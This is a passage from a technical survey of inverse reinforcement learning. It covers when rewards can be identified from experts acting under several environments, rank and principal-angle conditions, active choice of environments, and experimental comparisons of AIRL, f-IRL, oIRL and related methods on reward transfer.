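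The expert from the three-state world receives a penalty of 0.5 for choosing b in S. The unknowns are g, the extra reward for choosing a in S, and d, the extra reward for being in A rather than B. On the original roads, the expert picks a with probability 0.909, which gives g + 0.9d = 2.3. With the roads swapped, the expert picks b with probability 0.786, which gives g − 0.9d = −1.3. Only g = 0.5 and d = 2 satisfy both equations, and these are the true values. The state-only method, using only the original roads, got d = 2.56 and no penalty.

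The calculation assumes that the expert knows about the swap and has replanned. If the expert instead keeps choosing a with probability 0.909 out of habit, the equation after the swap becomes g − 0.9d = 2.3. The solution is then g = 2.3 and d = 0, so the observer wrongly concludes that the expert likes choosing a for its own sake. Both equations hold exactly, so the observer cannot detect the error from the data.

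### From many environments to two

Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh studied this approach in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), following a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh. According to Cao and colleagues, this work showed that observing experts in several suitably chosen environments determines a state-only reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor. The scale is unknown because the experts are not entropy-regularised.

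With entropy-regularised experts, two environments are usually enough, even for rewards that depend on actions. In each world, the reward equals log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')] for some value function V. Since both experts have the same reward, the two expressions must agree:

log π₀(a|s) + V₀(s) − γE₀[V₀(s')] = log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s')]

The observer knows both policies and both sets of dynamics, so only the value functions V₀ and V₁ are unknown. With 100 states and ten actions, this gives 1,000 linear equations in 200 unknowns. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations determine the value functions up to constants, and prove that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant.

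They add that there may be no solution. In the example with 100 states, the two policies contain 1,800 independent numbers, while a reward has only 999 apart from the constant. A shared reward therefore puts 801 constraints on the policies, and the observer can test the assumption by checking whether they hold. A single expert's behaviour provides no such test if the reward is unrestricted.

### The rank condition

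Cao and colleagues did not check their condition in their own experiments, and its definition makes it awkward to check. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Paul Rolland and colleagues, replaces it with an equivalent condition on the rank of one matrix. In the notation used earlier for the subspace U_T, the condition is

rank[E − γT₀, E − γT₁] = 2|S| − 1

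where |S| is the number of states. The columns of the left block span U_T₀, the set of reward errors that the first expert's behaviour cannot reveal, and the columns of the right block span U_T₁. Each subspace has |S| dimensions, so together they could span at most 2|S|. But adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so they always have that direction in common and the highest possible rank is 2|S| − 1. The condition requires them to have nothing else in common. Any other error that one expert's behaviour hides must then show up in the other's.

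Rolland and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The table shows the condition applied to pairs of worlds based on the three-state example, where the required rank is 5.

| Worlds the observer watches | Rank | What remains open besides a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Original roads, and the same roads with wind | 3 | Everything that one expert leaves open |
| Original roads and swapped roads | 4 | Reward in S against reward in A and B |
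| Original roads, and the same roads with an option to stay in B | 4 | Reward for choosing a in S against reward in A |
| Swapped roads, and original roads with an option to stay in B | 5 | Nothing |

Swapping the roads separates g from d, but the agent still returns to S at every second step in both worlds. The rewards of −10, +10 and +8 from the previous section therefore fit both experts just as well as the true rewards of 0, +1 and −1 do.

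In larger worlds, small differences are often enough to meet the condition. Rolland and colleagues drew random dynamics for 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, the highest possible, in all 100 draws. They also tested a grid of 100 cells in which the agent's moves sometimes don't go as intended. Two experts who differed only in how often this happened (noise levels of 0.2 and 0.4) were enough to recover an action-dependent reward up to a constant.

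Transfer to one particular world requires less. Every reward that fits both experts gives the right policy in a third world if and only if watching a third expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. Rolland and colleagues express this condition as another rank test. The experts on the original and swapped roads pass it for the slippery roads, where the agent also returns to S at every second step, but fail it for the world with an option to stay in B.

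The same test works for discount factors. An observer who watches two experts with different discount factors in one environment can predict behaviour there under any other discount factor, provided that one action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions. An action that stays put in every state meets this requirement because its transition matrix is the identity.

### Variables that no action affects

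Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards cannot be identified from any number of experts in environments with an exogenous variable. An exogenous variable is a part of the state whose next value depends only on its current value, whatever the agent does. The weather is one example, and economists often treat market demand as another.

Suppose sunshine adds to the driver's reward. No choice of route makes sunny days more frequent, so this part of the reward doesn't affect the driving. Watching drivers in cities with different climates doesn't reveal it either, because they can't change the weather. Any reward h(x) that depends only on the exogenous variable x lies in U_T for each of these worlds, so it also lies in their intersection.

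This gap does no harm as long as the variable remains exogenous, but the missing part of the reward matters if the driver can later move to a sunnier city.

Rolland and colleagues show the harmless case in a grid of 100 cells where the state also records one of four wind directions. The wind pushes the agent one cell in a direction drawn at random at each step. Using experts from different wind distributions never made the reward identifiable. But after four experts, further ones added nothing, and the recovered reward gave the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. They conjecture that four experts were enough because there are four wind directions.

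In their second case, from finance, a firm chooses how much to invest given its capital and an exogenous productivity level, each with 20 possible values. Two experts whose productivity shocks have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 give a rank of 552, below the required 799. The pair still passes the transfer test for a firm whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6.

Knowing the form of the reward removes the remaining ambiguity. If we know that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the two experts' behavior determines all three weights exactly, with no unknown constant.

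### Why a yes-or-no condition fails with real data

A tiny change in a matrix can alter its rank. Cao and colleagues warned that errors in the estimated policies and dynamics make it important for the equations to be well conditioned. Rolland and colleagues give a test that allows for errors in the dynamics. If there are k actions and each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true dynamics meet the rank condition whenever the second-smallest singular value of the condition's matrix, built from these estimates, exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. The test uses the second-smallest value because the smallest corresponds to the additive constant, which the rank condition leaves undetermined.

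This check confirms that the rank is 2|S| − 1, but it does not limit the damage from errors in the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which that damage is as large as possible.

There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and γ = 0.9. In the first world, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.25, except action 0 in state 0, which leads there with probability 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

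An observer might recover the reward with its sign reversed, so that state 1 gives a reward of −1. In the first world, actions have no effect on where the agent goes, so the expert chooses at random, which is also optimal under the reversed reward. In the second world, the expert's choices are almost random because the actions barely differ. With β = 0.01, the expert picks action 0 in state 0 about 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent under the reversed reward. It takes about 50,000 visits to state 0 for this gap to reach two standard errors. Until then, the reversed reward fits both experts' choices about as well as the true one.

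In a third world, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and action 1 takes it to state 1, which it never leaves. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step, but an agent with the reversed reward does so with probability 0.04. Averaged over the two starting states, the second agent loses about 4.81 in discounted return out of a possible 16.2, including the entropy bonuses. (The formula printed for this world puts the agent in state 1 where the calculation needs state 0. Taken literally, it would give a loss of about 1.1.)

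### Angles between dynamics

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank with a measure of how much the subspaces U_T₀ and U_T₁ differ in direction. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in U_T₀ and a direction in U_T₁. Each later principal angle is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those used for the earlier angles, again with one from each subspace. This gives |S| angles in increasing order.

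The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and a larger angle means it holds by a wider margin. For the original and swapped roads, the three angles are 0, 0 and 65 degrees. These worlds are very different in one respect, but the second angle is zero because the experts still leave one direction undetermined. For the swapped roads and the original roads with an option to stay in B, the angles are 0, 19 and 74 degrees. The example with the reversed reward has only two angles, and the second is 0.36 degrees for β = 0.01.

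Their Theorem 3.10 turns the second angle, θ₂, into a guarantee. Suppose that, under the learned reward, each of the two experts falls short of the optimum by at most ε̂. The learned reward is then ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

The constants η and σ depend on the type of randomness, the size of the rewards and other features of the problem. The first expert places the true reward inside a strip around the learned one, and the second places it inside another strip. The strips overlap in a small diamond if they cross at a wide angle, but if they are almost parallel, the diamond is long and thin, and the true reward may be far away at one of its tips. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 37 at 19 degrees and about 100,000 at 0.36 degrees.

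The other constants are much larger. For the usual entropy bonus, the exponential factor mentioned earlier also grows with 1/(1 − γ). With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, temperature 1, rewards between −1 and 1 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the formula multiplies ε̂ by about 10¹⁸, not counting the effect of the angle. With the Tsallis entropy, the factor is about 10¹². No realistic number of demonstrations would make ε̂ small enough for the bound to be useful. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether better ones exist. The theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss.

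Theorem 3.11 is the single-expert bound described earlier, with estimation errors now included. The loss in a new world is at most

(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max}

where D is again the greatest distance between two candidate rewards and θ_max the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the braces, but have no effect on the second. Once the second term is the larger one, only a smaller change of dynamics or a narrower class of rewards improves the guarantee.

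The second angle between two training worlds should therefore be as large as possible. If there is only one training world, the largest angle between it and the new world should be as small as possible.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an algorithm to find a reward that fits several experts. It starts from a guess and computes the optimal policy for that reward in each environment. It then raises the reward for taking an action in a state if the expert does so more often than that policy, lowers it if the expert does so less often, and repeats. The number of demonstrations needed from each expert grows as 1/ε̂².

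They tested the algorithm in a gridworld with wind. The wind direction is fixed in each environment, whereas in Rolland and colleagues' grid it is part of the state. The agent reaches the intended cell with probability 1 − β, and with probability β the wind pushes it one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. They varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations per expert from a thousand to a million. The test worlds had either a south wind, or no wind and the four moves shifted round by one, so that each action had a different effect.

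As β increased, the second angle between the experts' worlds grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one, and the loss fell in both test worlds. These results agree with the theorem about which pairs are informative, although a small gridworld can't show whether the size of the bound is right.

### Choosing which environments to watch

When the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain, an observer can choose which environment to watch the expert in next. For example, a robotics laboratory can change an object's weight in minutes, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

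Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis proposed such a method in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It searches for environments where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report that this method produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but came without guarantees. The later paper, which Dimitrakakis also worked on, provides a guarantee for a different selection rule.

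In the newer method, the observer has a fixed list of possible dynamics and a limited number of rounds. In each round, it picks one of the listed dynamics and receives one or more demonstrations of fixed length. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the observer knows the expert's temperature.

The rule for picking dynamics depends on how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to each possible change in the reward. A change that has no effect on behaviour under some dynamics can't be detected with any amount of data from those dynamics, while a few demonstrations are enough to detect one with a large effect. Villin and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a matrix, the second derivative of the optimal value with respect to the reward weights. They add up the matrices for all past rounds to see what the observer has already learned, then look for the dynamics that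 would add most where the total is still small.

In the three-state world, the observer can't learn g − 0.9d from either the original roads or the windy ones, so under the rule the observer would choose the swapped roads.

Since the matrices depend on the unknown reward, the algorithm first needs a rough estimate of it. It has two phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, the observer goes through the list in turn, returning to the start when it runs out.
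2. In the active phase, the observer re-estimates the reward after each round and picks the dynamics with the largest estimated gain in information.

Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst loss over the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/(nm). The number of items on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. The rate depends instead on the number of independent directions in which the listed dynamics can reveal the reward. Going through the list in turn throughout gives a guarantee that worsens as the list grows, because the observer keeps returning to dynamics that reveal nothing more about the reward.

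The active rule therefore has the better guarantee only when the list has more items than there are directions to learn. The paper's experiments with randomly generated dynamics don't meet that condition. They use ten sets of dynamics, each of which reveals about 80 directions or more, so the theorem doesn't explain the gains there. The proof also requires a warm-up whose length depends on the unknown reward. In the experiments, Villin and colleagues set the warm-up to a third of the rounds.

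For dynamics that are not on the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. It measures how strongly behaviour under the new dynamics depends on parts of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal. This is the same ambiguity that arises with a single expert, but limited to what the whole list leaves undetermined. Changing which dynamics are on the list can remove this term, but improving the rule for choosing among them can't.

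An imperfect expert adds another lasting error. If the expert's behaviour fits a reward slightly different from the intended one, the bound grows in proportion to the expert's worst loss on the list.

### What active choice gained in simulation

Villin and colleagues generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. The learner received one demonstration of 100 steps per round for 100 rounds. They then measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. Rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of dynamics in the "uniform" training lists, while in the "arbitrary" lists some pairs were close and others far apart. The table gives average losses over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

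| Method | Training environments | Uniform list | Arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward learning, list in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learning | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
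| RIME, one policy for all dynamics | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

On the uniform lists, nearly all the benefit comes from having several environments rather than from choosing among them. The active rule picked the ten environments about equally often. On the arbitrary lists, it favoured dynamics that transferred well to the others, and also the most isolated one, and reduced the loss by about a third compared with going through the list in turn. The best result, 12.63, comes from the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

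RIME trains a single policy to imitate experts from several environments, without learning a reward. On the uniform lists, it performed almost as well as the reward-learning methods, so low loss under new dynamics doesn't prove that a method has learned what the expert wants.

Behavioural cloning also learns no reward, but it beat reward learning from a single environment on both kinds of list, by 20.01 to 24.36 on the arbitrary ones. Villin and colleagues attribute the poor result of single-environment reward learning to the term that demonstrations can't reduce. That explains why the learned reward is wrong, but not why using it works less well than copying the expert's behaviour and ignoring the new dynamics.

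A likely reason is that an agent with a wrong reward uses it to plan, whereas a clone doesn't plan. In the three-state world, at the experiments' temperature of 0.05, if the learner knows the expert's exact policy on the original roads, the method sets the undetermined part of the reward to zero. This gives g = 1.28 and d = 0.58 instead of 0 and 2. If the roads then change so that b keeps the agent in A, the best plan is to stay there and collect +1 at every step. But the learned reward is 0.29 for being in A and 0.64 for choosing a in S, so the agent leaves A more than 95 per cent of the time to choose a again. Its true reward averages about 0.51 per step.

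The clone chooses at random in A, because both actions used to have the same effect, so it stays half the time and averages 0.67. In other worlds the learned reward does better than the clone. On the swapped roads, for instance, the same learned reward at temperature 1 leads to B less often than cloning does. The experiment shows that learning a reward from one environment can be worse than copying, but not that it generally is.

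The second experiment used 100 mazes of 49 cells with randomly placed walls. All had the same three goal cells, each with a reward between 0 and 1. When the observer actively chose mazes without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss it reached with 100 when it went through the mazes in turn. With a warm-up, active choice caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The active rule often picked mazes where walls cut off every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert moves at random, and Villin and colleagues point out that this shows all the reachable cells have the same reward. This is new information for the learner, because its reward has a separate entry for each action in each cell.

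When an expert heads for the goal in a solvable maze, the learner can explain the behavior by a reward for the goal or by rewards for the steps along the way. If the goal can't be reached, only an expert who valued the steps themselves would still take them. Similarly, the driver's observer could check whether the driver takes the same route on a day when the bakery is closed.

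## Algorithms that aim at disentangled rewards, and their results

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) for problems such as a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds are continuous. Nobody has a table of the robot's dynamics, so an observer can't write down every transition probability and solve a few equations, as in the three-state world. A computer has to fit the reward to data instead. AIRL needs only recorded demonstrations and an environment, usually a simulator, in which a learner can practise. Much of the later work on disentangled rewards builds on AIRL or competes with it.

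### A classifier that contains the policy

AIRL uses the training scheme of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from genuine examples. In AIRL, the genuine examples are the expert's steps and the imitations are the learner's. The learner improves by making its steps harder to distinguish from the expert's.

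Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, uses a simple form of this scheme. Its discriminator D(s,a) can be any function that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and the learner gets a higher reward for steps that look like the expert's. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. That constant can't guide a new agent in a new environment, so GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward.

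AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm can look up, so the discriminator only has to learn f. Its output also ends up at 0.5 everywhere, but f does not become constant. An output of 0.5 requires exp f(s,a) = π(a|s). By then π is the expert's policy, so f equals log π(a|s), which is the advantage.

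Suppose the learner in the three-state world starts by picking *a* in *S* half the time, while the expert picks it with probability 0.858. A fully trained discriminator gives *D* = 0.858/(0.858 + 0.5) = 0.63 for *a* and 0.142/(0.142 + 0.5) = 0.22 for *b*. AIRL's reward to the learner is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which simplifies to *f* − log π. This reward is +0.54 for *a* and −1.26 for *b*, so the learner picks *a* more often. As its policy approaches the expert's, both rewards shrink to zero, while *f* stays at −0.15 for *a* and −1.95 for *b*.

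The term −log π averages out to the entropy of the learner's choice. The learner is therefore an entropy-regularised agent whose reward is f, and AIRL repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to tell the expert's steps from the learner's.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for the recorded steps.
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning method.

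Chelsea Finn and others had earlier proposed applying the same formula to whole trajectories instead of single steps. Fu and colleagues implemented this under the name GAN-GCL and found that it learned poorly, because a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy little guidance.

### Separating the reward from the value function

So far, AIRL recovers only the advantage, which makes an agent copy the expert under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions:

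f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is the candidate reward, and h is a learned potential. Training the discriminator fits both together. The researcher then discards h and uses g to train a new policy in the new environment.

Theorem C.1 states what g and h become if training reaches its optimum. It assumes deterministic dynamics, a state-only true reward and the decomposability condition. At the optimum, f equals the advantage, and in a deterministic world the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Hence

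g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

for every possible step. Rearranging, γ[h(s') − V(s')] must equal a quantity that depends only on s. As in the proof of Theorem 5.1, decomposability then makes h − V a constant c, and substituting h = V + c back gives g = r + (1 − γ)c. The candidate reward is then the true reward up to a constant, and the potential is the expert's value function up to another.

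In the original three-state world, which is not decomposable, these equations do not determine g(S) relative to g(A) and g(B), so AIRL could return the rewards −10, +10 and +8 discussed earlier.

AIRL needs both the potential h and the restriction of g to states. Without h, a state-only g could not reproduce the advantage, which differs between actions. If g can also depend on the action, then in a deterministic world every h can be paired with a g that gives the same f. Each such g is a reward that fits the expert, and the discriminator's loss is the same for all of them, so minimizing it does not favor the true reward over the advantage.

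### When outcomes are random

Besides the flaw in the decomposability condition, there is another reason the assumption of deterministic dynamics matters. With a state-only g, the function f depends on the action only through the next state. This is enough in a deterministic world, because two actions that lead to the same state are equally valuable under a state-only reward. It fails when outcomes are random. If an agent on the slippery roads picks b and slips to A, f gives the step the same score as if the agent had picked a. The ideal discriminator requires f = log π(a|s), which depends on the action the agent picked and not on where it ended up.

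For random worlds, Fu and colleagues describe f as a "single-sample estimate" of the advantage. Averaged over outcomes, f equals the advantage when g = r and h = V, but the discriminator's loss also penalises scatter around that average, which pushes h away from V. The effect can be calculated for the slippery version of the three-state world, where each action misses its usual destination one time in ten. If the discriminator and the policy both train until neither changes, the learner picks action a with probability 0.736 instead of the expert's 0.808, and the recovered reward puts A only 1.42 above B instead of 2. In this example the error affects only the strength of the preference, so an agent with the learned reward would still head for A after a swap, but Theorem C.1 does not guarantee this for larger random worlds.

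### Before training reaches its optimum

Both results about f apply to the end of training, when the learner already matches the expert. Fu and colleagues also argue that each earlier update of the discriminator is a step of maximum-likelihood IRL, the standard method of adjusting a reward to make the expert's behaviour more probable. Ni and colleagues dispute this. The argument requires exp f(s,a) to be the optimal policy for the reward f, and the learner to have that policy already. They show that both conditions hold only at the global optimum, so AIRL may be following a biased objective before it gets there.

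A fully trained f also depends on the learner's current policy. It equals log π(a|s) for the expert's policy plus the logarithm of a ratio, which is how often the expert visits the state divided by how often the learner does. When the learner in the three-state world picks action a only half the time, it visits A less often than the expert does, so f in A is −0.15 instead of −0.69. This difference helps the learner improve, but if training stops early, the learned reward partly reflects the learner's shortcomings.

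Fu and colleagues also noticed that a discriminator trained only on the latest policy can lose what it learned about earlier, worse policies. The resulting reward may work for an agent that is already good, but a new agent starts out bad and must learn from the reward in situations the discriminator no longer handles well. To reduce the problem, they mixed steps from the previous 20 iterations into the discriminator's training data.

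### The 2017 experiments

The simplest test used randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the agent received a reward of 1 for any action in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when its learned reward depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when the reward also depended on the action. When Fu and colleagues drew new transition probabilities and trained agents on each reward, the state-only reward produced optimal performance, while the other produced performance only slightly better than choosing actions at random. This is expected, because the advantage rewards copying the expert's actions, which is of little use when every action has new consequences.

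The paper describes the transition probabilities only as randomly drawn. If actions in these worlds had random outcomes, Theorem C.1 does not cover the experiment, and the success suggests the method can tolerate some departure from its assumptions.

The other transfer tests used simulated physics. In the maze, a point mass had to go around a wall to reach a goal, passing on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the second task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. For each learned reward, they trained a new policy in the changed environment and scored it by the true reward. They also tested GAIL's trained policy in the new environment without retraining it. The table gives their reported average scores over five runs.

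| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | No learned reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | (True reward) | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL with a state-only reward closed 98 per cent of the performance gap between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward. When the reward also depended on actions, AIRL did slightly worse than the copied policy. Agents trained on this reward tried to follow the old route, as the copied policy did, but the wall now blocked it.

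On the ant, the state-only reward closed only about half the gap, earning 130.3 where 315.5 was possible. The disabled ant still learned a new way to move, turning to face forward and crawling with its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant ran sideways. No other method got the disabled ant to move forward at all. Fu and colleagues summarise their results as "optimal or near-optimal", which fits the maze result much better than the ant result.

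GAN-GCL also failed with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states isn't enough on its own. Fu and colleagues think GAN-GCL could learn disentangled rewards in principle, but it did badly even in the original tasks. The comparison between the two forms of AIRL is therefore the most informative, since they differ mainly in whether g can depend on the action.

The function g in these physics experiments was also linear, while h was a small neural network. A linear function of position can express "further right is better" but not a preference for a winding path. In the maze, this limit may have helped the state-only restriction keep unwanted shaping out of g. Linearity alone was not enough, because AIRL failed when the reward depended on both states and actions.

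### What the restriction costs in ordinary imitation

Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL without changing the dynamics. On Half-Cheetah, AIRL with a state-only reward scored less than half as much as AIRL with a state-action reward. The gap was modest on the other three tasks, where the state-only version scored 1,089 against 1,239 on the healthy ant, 136 against 139 on a swimming robot, and −222 against −205 on a pendulum. With 50 demonstrations per task, the state-action version performed about as well as GAIL.

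Later results from Ni and colleagues make it less likely that the torque penalty was the main cause of AIRL's large loss on Half-Cheetah. On their version of the task, two state-only methods, f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL, reached between 91 and 98 per cent of the expert's return. Ni and colleagues used a different expert and training algorithm, so these scores aren't directly comparable with AIRL's. Still, a state-only reward was evidently enough to produce nearly expert behaviour on this kind of task, which suggests that AIRL's loss came mostly from training difficulties.

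### Matching where the expert goes

Ni and colleagues propose f-IRL, which adjusts a state-only reward until an agent trained on it visits each state as often as the expert does. The method doesn't use a potential. The "f" refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions, and is unrelated to the f in AIRL's discriminator.

Let ρ_E(s) be the share of time the expert spends in state s, and ρ(s) the share for an entropy-regularised agent with the current reward. For one member of the family, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, gradient descent changes the reward parameters in the direction

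cov( Σ_t ρ_E(s_t)/ρ(s_t), Σ_t ∇r(s_t) )

where cov is the covariance over the agent's trajectories, both sums run over the steps of a trajectory, and ∇r is the derivative of the reward with respect to its parameters. The ratio ρ_E/ρ is large in states that the agent visits too rarely. The update therefore raises the total reward of trajectories that pass through many such states. The algorithm alternates between training the agent on the current reward and making one of these updates.

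Since the method needs only the expert's states, it can learn from recordings that don't show the actions. A designer can also specify the desired distribution directly, without an expert. The covariance is exact in theory, but it is of little use when the agent is far from the expert. So in the harder tasks, Ni and colleagues calculated it from a mixture of the agent's and the expert's trajectories, which biases the update until the agent's trajectories match the expert's.

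The f-IRL paper then tested whether each learned reward could train a new agent from scratch in the same environment. Reuse requires this, and scores obtained during training don't test it. With one demonstration, agents trained on f-IRL's rewards reached 93 per cent of the expert's return on a hopping robot, 88 per cent on a walker, 102 per cent on Half-Cheetah and 82 per cent on the ant. Maximum-entropy IRL, a simpler method that raises the reward of states the expert visits more than the agent does, did about as well on the same four robots, with 93, 92, 96 and 79 per cent.

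An agent trained on AIRL's reward for Half-Cheetah ended at −3 per cent of the expert's return. This is weak evidence of what AIRL can do when it works, because the same version had reached only 19 per cent during imitation and close to zero on the other three tasks. Ni and colleagues had reimplemented AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a different reinforcement learning method, and report that it failed on those three tasks despite extensive tuning. They cite two other groups with similar findings.

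### Repeating the ant experiment

Ni and colleagues repeated the transfer to the disabled ant with code from the 2017 study and 16 demonstrations. An agent trained on f-IRL's reward scored 141.1, and one trained on the reward from maximum-entropy IRL scored 145.5. They also ran AIRL but couldn't match the published result, so their comparison uses the 2017 figure of 130.3. (For the copied GAIL policy they give −29.9, which is the 2017 score for the maze. The ant's score was −58.8.)

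One independent group found that a state-only reward can transfer to the disabled ant, but did not reproduce AIRL's success. The older, simpler method did at least as well as both newer ones. This suggests that AIRL's discriminator and potential are not essential to the transfer, and that the restriction to states, which all three methods share, matters more.

The three scores, between 130 and 146, are all less than half of the 315.5 from training on the true reward. The newer scores aren't entirely comparable with that figure, which also comes from 2017, when Fu and colleagues trained the agents with a different method, trust region policy optimisation. Even so, the three algorithms fell short by a similar amount, although they learn state-only rewards in different ways. If the ant's true reward includes a penalty for its actions, part of the shortfall could come from restricting the learned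 reward to states, but neither study tests this.

### Dividing the task into options

*oIRL* (2020) starts from the idea that one reward function may be too crude for a task with several stages. It combines AIRL with options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps until a learned rule ends them. A higher-level policy chooses among the options. Each option has its own discriminator and state-only reward, and the potential is the value function of the whole hierarchy.

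Some tests doubled the length of the ant's legs ("big ant") or shortened one leg ("amputated ant"). Others changed a maze or combined a changed body with a two-stage task, such as moving round a block and then pushing it out of the way. The table gives average returns over ten runs for the two grid mazes and 100 runs for the ants.

| Test | AIRL | Two options | Four options | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
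| Big ant | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Amputated ant | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Maze with a gap in a row of lava | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a moved barrier | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Big ant in a maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Amputated ant in a maze | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Big ant pushing a block | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Amputated ant pushing a block | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

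Options helped most in the tasks with several stages. On simple walking, the benefit was small or inconsistent. Using two options did worse than AIRL on the amputated ant, and every method almost completely failed on the big ant.

*oIRL* presents these scores as evidence for disentangled rewards, but its experiments tested the trained policies directly in the new environments, without training a new agent on the learned rewards. The scores therefore show that policies with options are more robust to these changes than AIRL's single policy, but not which method learned the better reward. For the same reason, AIRL's score of 134.3 on the amputated ant does not replicate the 2017 result, where the agent had to learn a new gait from the reward. The injury was also easier to adapt to, with one short leg instead of two disabled ones.

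The theory in *oIRL* also has a gap. It argues that each option's reward equals the true reward plus a constant, which can differ between options. Adding the same constant everywhere has no effect on behaviour. But if one option's constant is higher than another's, an agent retrained on these rewards can collect more by staying in that option, whether or not it suits the task.

### Does the learner's training method matter?

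AIRL does not specify a reinforcement learning method, and two papers from 2024 argue that this choice determines whether the reward transfers. On-policy methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only from steps the current policy has just taken. Off-policy methods, such as SAC, store old steps and reuse them, so they need much less new experience.

Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared AIRL with PPO and AIRL with SAC on two mazes and the ant, with five runs each. The SAC version learned to imitate the expert faster and reached higher returns, but its reward worked very badly for training agents in new environments. They therefore recommend PPO for learning the reward and SAC for training the new agent on it.

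AIRL with SAC could barely imitate anything in Ni and colleagues' experiments, but it imitated better than the PPO version in Zhang and Zhou's. The set-ups were very different. Ni and colleagues gave it between one and 16 expert trajectories and required a state-only discriminator, whereas Zhang and Zhou collected demonstrations in a buffer of a million entries. A poor score for AIRL may therefore reflect the implementation as much as the method.

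Zhang and Zhou attribute the failed transfer to SAC's entropy bonus. In their analysis, the reward recovered with SAC is

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s) + γλE[log π(a'|s')]

where f is an arbitrary function of the state, λ is the temperature, and π is the expert's policy. The last term depends on the policy and hence on the training dynamics. With PPO, that term is missing, and they conclude that the reward is free of the dynamics.

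The argument doesn't establish this. Removing the last term doesn't make the reward disentangled, because the shaping term γE[f(s')] − f(s), which appears in both cases, can still tie the reward to the training dynamics. The theorem also assumes an expert that is optimal without an entropy bonus. If such an expert has a single best action in each state of a finite world, it takes that action with probability 1, so log π = 0 and the last term disappears.

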